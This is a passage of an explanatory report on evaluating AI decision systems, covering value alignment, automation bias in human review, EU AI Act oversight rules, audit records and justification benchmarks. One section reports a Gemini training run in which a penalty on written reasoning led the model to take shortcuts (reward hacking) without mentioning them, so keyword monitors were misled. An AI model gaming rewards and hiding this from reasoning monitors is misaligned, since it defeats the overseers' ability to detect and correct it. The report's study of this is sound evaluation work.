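Another group in the programme tried the fourth target on health insurance. In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (October 2025), Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues compared language models with *case-based reasoning*, an older technique that decides a new case by finding similar past ones. The systems had to choose among four insurance plans for three invented people: Alex, who avoids all risk (a risk tolerance of 0), Brie, who is moderate (0.5), and Chad, who welcomes risk (1).

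The case-based system uses the most similar cases in its memory to estimate the risk tolerance each plan reflects, then picks the plan whose estimate is closest to the target. GPT-4 and GPT-5 received a description of the buyer in words and used the voting method from Hu and colleagues. For Brie, five votes under her own prompt counted in favour of a plan, and five votes under Alex's and Chad's prompts counted against it.

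Each system answered 1,000 test questions for each buyer. The case-based system and GPT-4 both matched 89.2% of the reference answers, and GPT-5 matched 89.5%, a lead of about nine decisions out of 3,000. All three systems did best for Alex and worst for Brie, but the case-based system did better for Brie than the language models did.

That last difference is hard to interpret because no real buyer supplied the reference answers. The original dataset described buyers as high or low on two attributes, risk tolerance and the wish for a wide choice of services. Mainali and colleagues converted the four combinations into scores of 0.01, 0.34, 0.67 and 1, then trained a neural network on these scores to estimate the risk tolerance behind every plan. The middle of this scale therefore seems to mix caution about risk with the wish for choice. Brie's 0.5 also falls between two of the original scores,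 so her "correct" plans depend heavily on how the network estimated values between them. Some of the errors counted against the language models for Brie may therefore be errors in the network's estimates.

The case-based system also had 5,000 labelled training cases, while the language models had none. This affects the fairness of the comparison because the training labels and the reference answers came from the same network, so the case-based system could learn the network's quirks. The questions were also variations on 20 originals, and the researchers split them at random, so many test questions probably had near copies in the training set.

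An insurer that already has thousands of labelled choices can reasonably use them. But to find out which method better matches a person, researchers would have to give the language models some of the same examples and take the reference answers from real buyers. They should also include a simple rule as a baseline, because the language models' near-perfect results for Alex and Chad suggest that "pick the safest plan" and "pick the riskiest plan" might do almost as well.

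### Do people just trust a system that shares their bias?

The main objection to matching a person's values is that people may trust a system because it shares their bias, not because it decides well. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of trust among 263 people who lacked the medical training to judge triage decisions. Participants made triage choices, then saw a simulated decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%.

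Political beliefs have a similar effect. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, ran three experiments with 804 people in total. Participants read about an AI system that had flagged an unusual pattern, such as a loan manager who rejected same-sex couples more often than expected, or a judge who ruled against polluting companies unusually often. Participants trusted the system more, and thought it fairer, when its finding suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for their general attitudes to AI.

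The case for matching individuals in DARPA's In the Moment program starts from the fact that experts disagree. Turek argues in DARPA's announcement that fixed values won't work in combat, because situations and commanders' intentions change. McVay and colleagues likewise distinguish alignment to universal, static values from alignment that adapts to the user, the task and the setting. A system still has priorities even if nobody sets them. In tests by Hu and colleagues, Falcon-7B chose the option that reflected a high level of an attribute 61% of the time when it was given no target.

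This is a good argument for measuring a system's priorities and making them adjustable, but a weaker one for copying whichever medic is on duty, because the patients bear the consequences. Brie would bear the consequences of her own insurance choice, so a system that chooses for her should use her attitude to risk. A wounded soldier has no such reason to accept a medic's preference for members of the medic's own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a system that put its user's unit ahead of more urgent cases would produce unlawful decisions, even if the user trusted it.

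Accuracy also matters alongside alignment. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that delegating a specific kind of decision can be the best choice even when the system's values differ significantly from the user's, if the system is more accurate or has more options available. A medic who always picks the system with the values closest to their own might therefore pick the worse one.

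By adding cases with a clear medical error, an evaluator can test whether medics trust a system too much because it shares their priorities. The medics would choose between that system, which sometimes gives a dangerous drug dose, and one that has different but acceptable priorities and makes no such errors. If they still delegated to the first system, their trust would be a poor guide to its safety. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that aligned systems will often need to gauge and counter overtrust themselves.

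### AI that reasons as its users would

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many people want an AI system that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that explains this reasoning truthfully. Checking whether decisions match is not enough to test for this, because two systems can make the same choice for different reasons. One might treat the thief first because of the injuries, and another because the thief is nearer. A contrast pair that changes only the distances would distinguish the two systems.

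A survey asked 150 people in the US which of three equally accurate kinds of AI they preferred, if any. One kind's reasoning was hidden, another's was unfamiliar, and the third's was human-like. A statistically significant majority preferred human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting.

The survey supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper. Participants read that the human-like system reasoned the way "a thoughtful, informed person" would, not the way they would themselves. People may want thoughtful reasoning without wanting the AI to reason as they do. Participants also read that the systems were equally accurate, which is hard to interpret for moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. In more detailed questions about driverless cars and kidney allocation, however, over a quarter of participants rated it essential that the AI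 decide much as they would.

Keswani and colleagues also cite interviews suggesting that medics don't need a colleague's judgment to match their own exactly before they delegate. Medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal danger than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in triage were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured their own group. This suggests that an evaluator could combine two of the targets, first checking that every decision is in the set of acceptable answers and only then measuring how closely the system matches a particular person.

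That second measurement needs care because people don't always decide as they say they do. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring manager says she values diverse educational backgrounds but mostly picks graduates of elite universities. A system fitted to her past choices would copy that habit, whereas Keswani and colleagues want it to follow the reasoning she endorses. An evaluator should therefore record both what people choose and what they would defend on reflection, and report how often the system agrees with each. The evaluator should also repeat some questions a few weeks later, since people's moral choices can change over time. If a medic gives the same answer only 80% of the time, a system that matches 80% of that medic's answers may agree with the medic about as closely as anyone can measure.

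## How do you test whether human oversight catches mistakes?

Many organisations respond to the risk of AI errors by having an official approve each decision before it takes effect. The decision Ms Hale receives then depends on both the official and the model, so an evaluator has to test them together. A plan to send doubtful cases to a person is not evidence that the person will correct them. For example, Seck counted no silent errors for Cognitive Core because the system held both of its wrong answers for review, but that count does not show whether a reviewer would have changed them.

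### Four arms

A proper experiment assigns cases at random to four conditions, which researchers call arms.

| Arm | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Officials decide alone | How well they do without advice |
| The AI system decides alone | Whether adding an official helps at all |
| Officials decide with the system's real advice | The performance to expect in use |
| Officials decide with advice that includes planted errors | How often they notice a wrong recommendation |

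Leaving out the model-only arm can make a harmful review step look useful. Suppose officials alone are right in 80% of cases, the model alone in 95%, and officials with the model in 90%. The officials do better with the model's advice than without it, but their review lowers accuracy from the model's 95% to 90%.

Comparing the first and fourth arms shows how much wrong advice lowers people's accuracy. If officials working alone get 80% of a set of cases right, but only 50% when the same cases come with a wrong recommendation, the advice has lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. The same people can work in several arms, provided the order varies and nobody sees a case twice. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus charts of the AI's possible ethnic bias, in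 varying order.

Errors planted to test reviewers should copy mistakes the system has made, and wrong recommendations should be about as common as in ordinary work. Reviewers who have good reason to relax when one recommendation in 20 is wrong soon learn to check everything when half are wrong. A realistic error rate requires many reviews, because at 5% it takes 2,000 to collect 100 errors. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests but not which ones. In a live trial, the agency also needs a safeguard that withdraws a planted refusal before it reaches an applicant.

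### What to count

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct | A reviewer who rejects everything scores 100% |
| Correct advice overruled | Share of right recommendations that reviewers change | A reviewer who approves everything scores 0% |
| Silent error rate | Share of all decisions that are wrong and take effect without review | It is zero if every case goes to a reviewer, however careless |
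| Share escalated | Share of cases the system sends to a person | They may be the wrong cases |
| Review time | Minutes per case | An average hides approvals given in seconds |
| Late-shift performance | Errors caught in the last hour compared with the first | Harder cases may arrive later in the day |

A count of silent errors includes only mistakes that nobody reviewed, so it leaves out wrong recommendations that a reviewer approved. These do the applicant the same harm, and the evaluator has to count them separately.

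The first two measures decide whether review reduces errors. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly overrule, review helps only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

If the system makes 50 errors on 1,000 applications, reviewers who correct 60% of them remove 30 errors. If they also overrule 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, they add 19 errors, and the total falls from 50 to 39. If they overrule 4%, they add 38, and the total rises to 58. The more accurate the system is, the fewer wrongly overruled recommendations it takes to outweigh the corrections. If the system made only ten errors per 1,000, the same reviewers would remove six, so wrongly overruling seven correct recommendations would do more harm than good. The formula gives wrong grants and wrong refusals equal weight, which an agency may want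 to change.

Fatigue is harder to study. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for a trial with ChatGPT-4o, lists fatigue during long shifts as a suspected reason why doctors accept AI advice uncritically. A session of an hour or so ends before this kind of fatigue sets in, so an evaluator would have to spread planted errors evenly over whole shifts to test its effect.

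### Escalating more cases can produce more errors

A hypothetical agency decides 1,000 applications a week using a system that gets 100 of them wrong. The system gives each decision a confidence score and sends those with the lowest scores to reviewers, who together have 2,000 minutes a week and spend at most ten minutes on each case. The table assumes reviewers catch fewer errors when they hurry and never overrule a correct decision.

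| Decided automatically | Sent to reviewers | Silent errors | Minutes per review | Errors caught | Errors missed in review | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100 | – | – | 0 | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 10 | 90% | 4 | 64 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 10 | 90% | 6 | 46 |
| 60% | 400 | 20 | 5 | 60% | 32 | 52 |
| 40% | 600 | 10 | 3.3 | 40% | 54 | 64 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 20% | 80 | 80 |

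As the system escalates more cases, silent errors fall steadily, but total errors fall to 46 and then climb again. An agency that tried to minimize only silent errors would send everything to its reviewers and end up with 80 wrong decisions a week. Doubling the reviewers' hours would move the low point, because they could then spend ten minutes on each of 400 cases, miss only eight errors, and bring the total down to 28.

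Developers often publish a *risk–coverage curve*, which plots the error rate among automatic decisions against the share of cases decided automatically. Here the error rate falls from 10% to 2.5% as the automatic share drops from 100% to 40%. The curve leaves out what happens in the review queue, so escalating more cases always seems better if the confidence scores are any good.

An agency that wants to draw its own version of the U has to measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch at several workloads. It also has to check a random sample of the automatic decisions, because reviewers never see the model's most confident mistakes. At the 80% setting, ten errors in a sample of 200 would suggest about 40 undetected errors among the 800 automatic decisions.

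### When people improve on a system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that all measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, by a standardised difference of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

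The average conceals two opposite patterns. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments, with the same design and the same AI accuracy, shows both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

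Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. If that is right, a review step that improves decisions today may worsen them after a model upgrade, so the agency has to repeat the test after upgrading. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. But the results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers who didn't face an official's time pressure or responsibilities.

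A trial with doctors fits the second pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, which is now long out of date. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources. The median time per case was 519 seconds with the model and 565 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

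### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Researchers can also run such a test on real decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release someone on a promise to return or to require cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on age and criminal history.

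Selective labels make errors hard to count, because nobody knows what people who got cash bail would have done if released on a promise. Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge releases 750, of whom 100 reoffend and 650 do not. With the score, the judge releases 720, of whom 90 reoffend and 630 do not. The number of people who would stay out of trouble if released is unknown, but it should be about the same in both arms. Releasing 20 fewer of them therefore means about 20 more unnecessary demands for bail. The score also leads to ten fewer releases of people who reoffend, so it adds about ten errors overall.

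In the real data, the score influenced decisions but made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and 69.9% without seeing it, while the share released without bail stayed at about three-quarters. Measuring only agreement would have shown that the score had an effect, but not whether it improved decisions.

The experiment had no arm in which decisions followed the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the score's error rate. That range is still enough to show that following the score alone would clearly have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did, so the judge protected some people from a harsh tool. For violent crime, one can conclude from the data that the judge's decisions were better overall only if one considers a missed offender at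 most about 2.9 times as bad as unnecessary bail. These are interim results from one county.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on courts and found that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) extends the comparison of the judge alone, the score alone and the judge using the score to a second randomised trial, in Utah.

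### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

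| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting reoffending. An agency should therefore test its own caseworkers on its own applications.

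*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in mid-2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower, twice the overall gap of 11.6 points.

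The advice was wrong in half the cases, far more often than is realistic, which exaggerates the average loss. But the high error rate may also have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be at work, so they may have caught a larger share of the errors. The trial also had no group of physicians working without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians, using ChatGPT-5.1 and the same share of planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings came from three models of different families, and planted errors may be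 easier for such models to detect than natural ones. Rao and Callison-Burch found with model judges that different models often make the same mistake. If the rating models shared ChatGPT-5.1's mistake, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. A screen that lets benefits staff approve a refusal with one click but requires a written explanation to overturn it could have the same effect, so an evaluator should test the actual screen staff use.

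### Reviewers who share the system's bias

A reviewer may also miss an error because it looks right to them. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured one racial group. According to HR Dive, people who worked without AI or with neutral AI chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices matched its bias, and when it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

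Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned that relying on the second might lead them to discriminate.

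Participants followed the system that ignored gender and the discriminatory one equally often. They had favoured women when deciding without AI. This preference disappeared with the system that ignored gender and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. But even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money.

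Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the discriminatory system more when it agreed with their own preferences. But those preferences influenced choices about as much when people had no system as when they had either one. People would agree more often with a system that shared their preferences even if its advice didn't strengthen those preferences. To tell whether reviewers are following the advice or just their own preferences, an evaluator can plant errors in both directions, such as wrongful refusals of Italian and of German applicants, and compare each reviewer's catch rate with the choices that reviewer makes unaided.

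### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies therefore legitimise poor systems. An agency can justify adopting a tool too unreliable to run alone by pointing to the official who approves its output, and that official then takes the blame for mistakes instead of the agency or the vendor. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

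Much of the evidence above supports his first claim, although the Wisconsin judge did better than the score. His second claim is about institutions, and experiments on reviewers can't settle it. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) shares part of the worry. In *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), it warns that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

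Defenders of oversight reply that it fails when organisations do it badly, and that reviewers need training, time, authority and a well-designed interface. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said users need guidance and training on when to override a recommendation. The professionals in the Italian and German study asked for the same, but also said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. Formal authority to override may therefore achieve little if managers discourage its use.

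The evidence for these remedies is uneven. The traffic-light trial is direct evidence for interface design. The trial in Pakistan shows that 20 hours of training did not remove automation bias, but it had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether training reduced it. An agency can test each remedy by giving it to half of the reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. If it does this before adoption, instead of only promising training, it will also produce much of the evidence Green asks for.

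### What Article 14 asks

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Article 14, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
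- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

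Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since professionals have followed an AI system despite a warning about discrimination. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For instance, a provider can't know that a benefits office will give its staff two minutes per case.

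The article does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefit eligibility, credit scoring and emergency triage, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it does not.

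## What must be recorded so that a decision can be audited?

When a reviewer approves a wrong decision, an appeal may be the last chance to correct it, and the tribunal then depends on what the agency recorded at the time. Suppose the agency's hybrid system refused Ms Hale. A model read her form and letter and filled in the fields, a rule program applied the rule, and an official approved the refusal. The only reason given in her notice is that her medical costs of $380 do not exceed $430. An auditor with only the notice can tell that the taxi fares are missing from the sum, but not why they are missing.

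| Part of the record | Entry for Ms Hale |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the system received them | The form and the letter, with the text the scanner extracted from each |
| Rules | The versions of the eligibility rule and the written guidance in force that day |
| Model | Exact version and settings |
| Prompt | The full instructions |
| Retrieved documents | The search query and three passages of guidance, none of them about travel |
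| Intermediate findings | Income $2,150, savings $4,000 and medicines $380 (form); taxi fares $120, classed as "transport" (letter) |
| Output | Refuse, with the calculation and the text of the notice |
| Reviewer's action | Approved the refusal without opening the letter |
| Times | The start and end of every step, including 40 seconds for the review |

The auditor can use this record to find the fault. The scanned text includes the $120, so the letter reached the system. The model identified the fares but didn't classify them as a medical cost, because the search never returned the guidance on travel to treatment. The rule program then calculated correctly from an incomplete figure, and the official who skipped the letter could not have noticed the error.

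Without a record of the retrieved documents, the auditor would probably have blamed the model, and the agency might have replaced it and kept the faulty search. With the full record, the agency can also look for other applicants whose letters mention transport and whose cases lack the same passage of guidance.

The agency has to store copies of what the system received rather than a link to the applicant's file, because the file will change. If Ms Hale sends her receipts a week after the refusal, an auditor who opens the current file may wrongly conclude that the system ignored them.

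### Four separate properties

A record can be good in one respect and useless in another, so an evaluator should check four properties separately.

A record is *complete* if an outsider can reconstruct every step from it alone. It is *protected from tampering* if nobody can change an entry without leaving a trace. A decision can be *rerun* if the auditor can feed the recorded inputs to the recorded versions of the system and check whether the same decision comes out. The *stated reasons are true* if they are the ones that produced the decision.

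The auditor can easily rerun the rule program, but the model is harder to rerun because the supplier may have withdrawn or changed the version the agency used. Even an unchanged model can give different results for the same case, so the auditor should run the case many times and report how often it ends in refusal. If the old model is no longer available, the auditor can still compare the recorded findings with the form and letter, then rerun the rule program on those findings.

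### How a hash chain works

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share one. In a *hash chain*, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end.

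In a toy version, the fingerprint starts at 0, and each entry's fingerprint is found by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the new amount and keeping the last three digits. The last column shows what happens if somebody later changes Ms Hale's fares from $120 to $40.

| Entry | Amount | Original fingerprint | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Taxi fares | 120 | 900 | 820 |
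| Total costs | 500 | 400 | 920 |

The change alters the fingerprints of that entry and the next, so an auditor who recalculates the chain gets a final value of 920 instead of 400. In this example, it would be easy to find other amounts that also produce 400, but with SHA-256 this is practically impossible.

Someone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recalculate all later fingerprints. To prevent this, the agency has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the tribunal. If the tribunal received the fingerprint 400 on the day of the decision, the agency can't later present a chain that ends in 920 as the original.

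Cognitive Core, the system for insurance appeals, keeps a ledger of this kind. But a hash chain protects a record only against later changes. It can't supply fares that the system never recorded or correct a false reason, and it doesn't keep an old model available for a rerun.

### Right decisions with incomplete reasons

A model can reach the right decision and justify it badly. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two answers correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because it was not covered. A claimant who received the first explanation might appeal, win the argument about the deadline, and then have the claim rejected again for lack of coverage.

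The benchmark scores the decision and its justification separately. Six open models answered 904 prompts about policies, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transactions, 16 times each. A language model then listed the claims in each answer's written reasoning without seeing the reference answer, and a program checked those claims. A justification counted as complete only if it used the right rule for each condition, reached the right finding on every required condition, supported those findings with evidence and combined them correctly. The final decision also had to be right.

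| Model | Right decision | Right decision, complete justification | Share of right decisions with incomplete justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% |
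| **Average** | **69.4%** | **45.2%** | **40.2%** |

The two DeepSeek models raise the last average, but for the other four it is still about 29% of right decisions. The larger model in each family did better, but the test did not include the strongest commercial models.

Part of the gap comes from a strict definition. A household within the income limit qualifies for Ms Hale's benefit regardless of its medical costs, so "income is $1,900" is enough to justify granting it. A scorer that required a finding on every condition would mark that justification incomplete. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a short argument can be valid and still fail their test. When they stopped checking how the findings were combined, the average gap fell only to 35.7%, so models also often left out rules, findings or evidence.

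Asking the models for fuller reasons barely helped. The researchers told them to cover every condition, rule, piece of evidence and step, first in ordinary prose and then in structured fields. The gap shrank by an average of 2.0 percentage points with prose and 1.3 with structured fields, and neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance. An agency therefore can't assume that a more detailed notice template will produce complete reasons.

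Three experts reviewed a sample of the answers and agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time. Some labels are therefore doubtful, but using the experts' labels instead changed the gap by less than two points on each task.

### Did the stated reason decide the case?

Zhao and colleagues measured whether the written reasons covered the required grounds. Even when they do, other factors may have led the model to its decision, and training can widen the gap between the written reasons and those factors.

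*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well in training without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

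*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run with a penalty on reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. Anyone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for such words would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

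The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so its percentages don't transfer to a benefits system. But the same problem could occur there if a supplier trains a model to write reasons that look acceptable, because the model may learn to leave out the unacceptable ones. An agency should ask its supplier whether the written reasoning affected the model's rewards in training.

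The agency itself can also test the reasons with contrast pairs. Ms Hale's notice says that the system refused her because $380 does not exceed $430. The evaluator adds $60 of medicines to her form, which brings her costs to $440 even without the fares. If the system still refuses her, the stated reason doesn't explain the refusal. The evaluator can also change something the notice doesn't mention, such as her postcode. If the decision changes and the reasons still refer only to medical costs, they omit a factor that affected the decision.

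Each version needs to be run several times. Passing the test shows that the decision depends on the stated fact, but it doesn't rule out other influences that the test didn't vary.

### Executable rules and written explanations

The problem is smaller when the explanation is the program that made the decision. With a rule program, the auditor can follow the conditions that led to the refusal and know that nothing else in the program contributed. Writing such programs by hand takes a lot of expert work, so researchers have tried using language models to write them.

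In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python rules for predicting medical outcomes. The model received statistics from past patients and thresholds it had suggested from general medical knowledge. It wrote a first set of rules, then repeatedly revised them after seeing examples of patients they misclassified. The software kept every valid version and chose the one that did best on a separate validation set of patients. That version then classified new patients without the language model.

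In one example from intensive care, the first version had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 15%, so it flagged nearly every patient. The researchers' software selected version 9, which was better balanced. An auditor can read each version in between and the model's explanation for each revision.

Rules can be easy to read and still perform badly. In one task, seven language model configurations wrote rules to predict depression from blood measurements, and half of the test patients had depression. GPT-5.5's rules had the highest average F1 score, 0.664, but labelling every patient as depressed would have scored 0.667. Its rules also wrongly flagged about 81% of the patients without depression, which can't be determined from the F1 score alone.

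The software checked that each program loaded and had valid syntax, but it did not test every path or verify the medical reasoning. The English comments explaining each branch, like any other written reason, can misstate the basis for it. A comment might say that a threshold marks kidney failure when the number came from a quirk of the training data. The code determines the decision, so an expert has to check the code and the grounds for each threshold. The agency should also record which model drafted the rules, because different models produced different balances of sensitivity and specificity.

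Rules that use fixed fields can't process free text, such as a letter. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a decision tree that branches on yes-or-no questions in plain language, which a model answers from the text. An auditor can see which questions led to a decision and dispute any of them. But each answer is still a model's judgment, as are the answers used by PolicyGuard's rule program.

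| Source of the explanation | Does it produce the decision? | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule program written by people | Yes | That the code matches the law and the facts are right |
| Rule program drafted by a model | Yes | The same, and the grounds for each threshold |
| Tree of questions that a model answers | Yes, through the model's answers | Each answer against the documents |
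| Reasoning the model writes before deciding | Possibly | Whether changing the stated facts changes the decision |
| Explanation written after the decision | No | Whether it matches what produced the decision |

One decision by a hybrid system may need several of these explanations. In Ms Hale's case, the rule program's trace fully explains why $380 led to a refusal, but only the model's recorded findings and the retrieved guidance explain why the figure was $380.

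### Testing auditability with planted faults

An evaluator can measure auditability in much the same way as human oversight, by giving auditors a set of decision records, some with known faults, and counting how many of the faults they find. The faults should cover all four properties, such as a missing page, an amount that someone changed after the decision, a rule version that was not yet in force, and a stated reason that contradicts the calculation. Some records should have no faults, so that the evaluator can also count false alarms.

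The evaluator should measure the share of faults found, the number of false alarms, the time per record and the agreement between auditors. The evaluator should also ask auditors to name the step that failed. An auditor who correctly says that Ms Hale's refusal was wrong, but attributes the error to the model instead of the search, has not found the fault.

Agreement between auditors shows whether a second auditor is worth the cost. Suppose two auditors each find 80% of the faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so together they find 96%. If they miss the same faults, the second auditor adds nothing. When every auditor misses a fault, the record may lack the information needed to find it.

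To test the record format, the evaluator can prepare two versions of each case, one with only the decision and its reasons and one with the full record. Each auditor sees one version of each case, chosen at random. If auditors find 30% of the faults with the short version and 75% with the full one, the extra fields are useful. If the two figures are the same, the agency may be storing a lot of personal data that doesn't help anyone.

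In a related RGDT-Bench test of automatic auditors, eighteen evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol, received the case, the model's reasoning and its decision, and scored how complete the justification was. The best AUROC was 0.71 across right and wrong decisions, but no evaluator exceeded 0.57 on right decisions alone, which is little better than chance. The evaluators were apparently better at detecting wrong decisions than missing reasons. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, accepted 98% of the complete justifications and about 90% of the incomplete ones.

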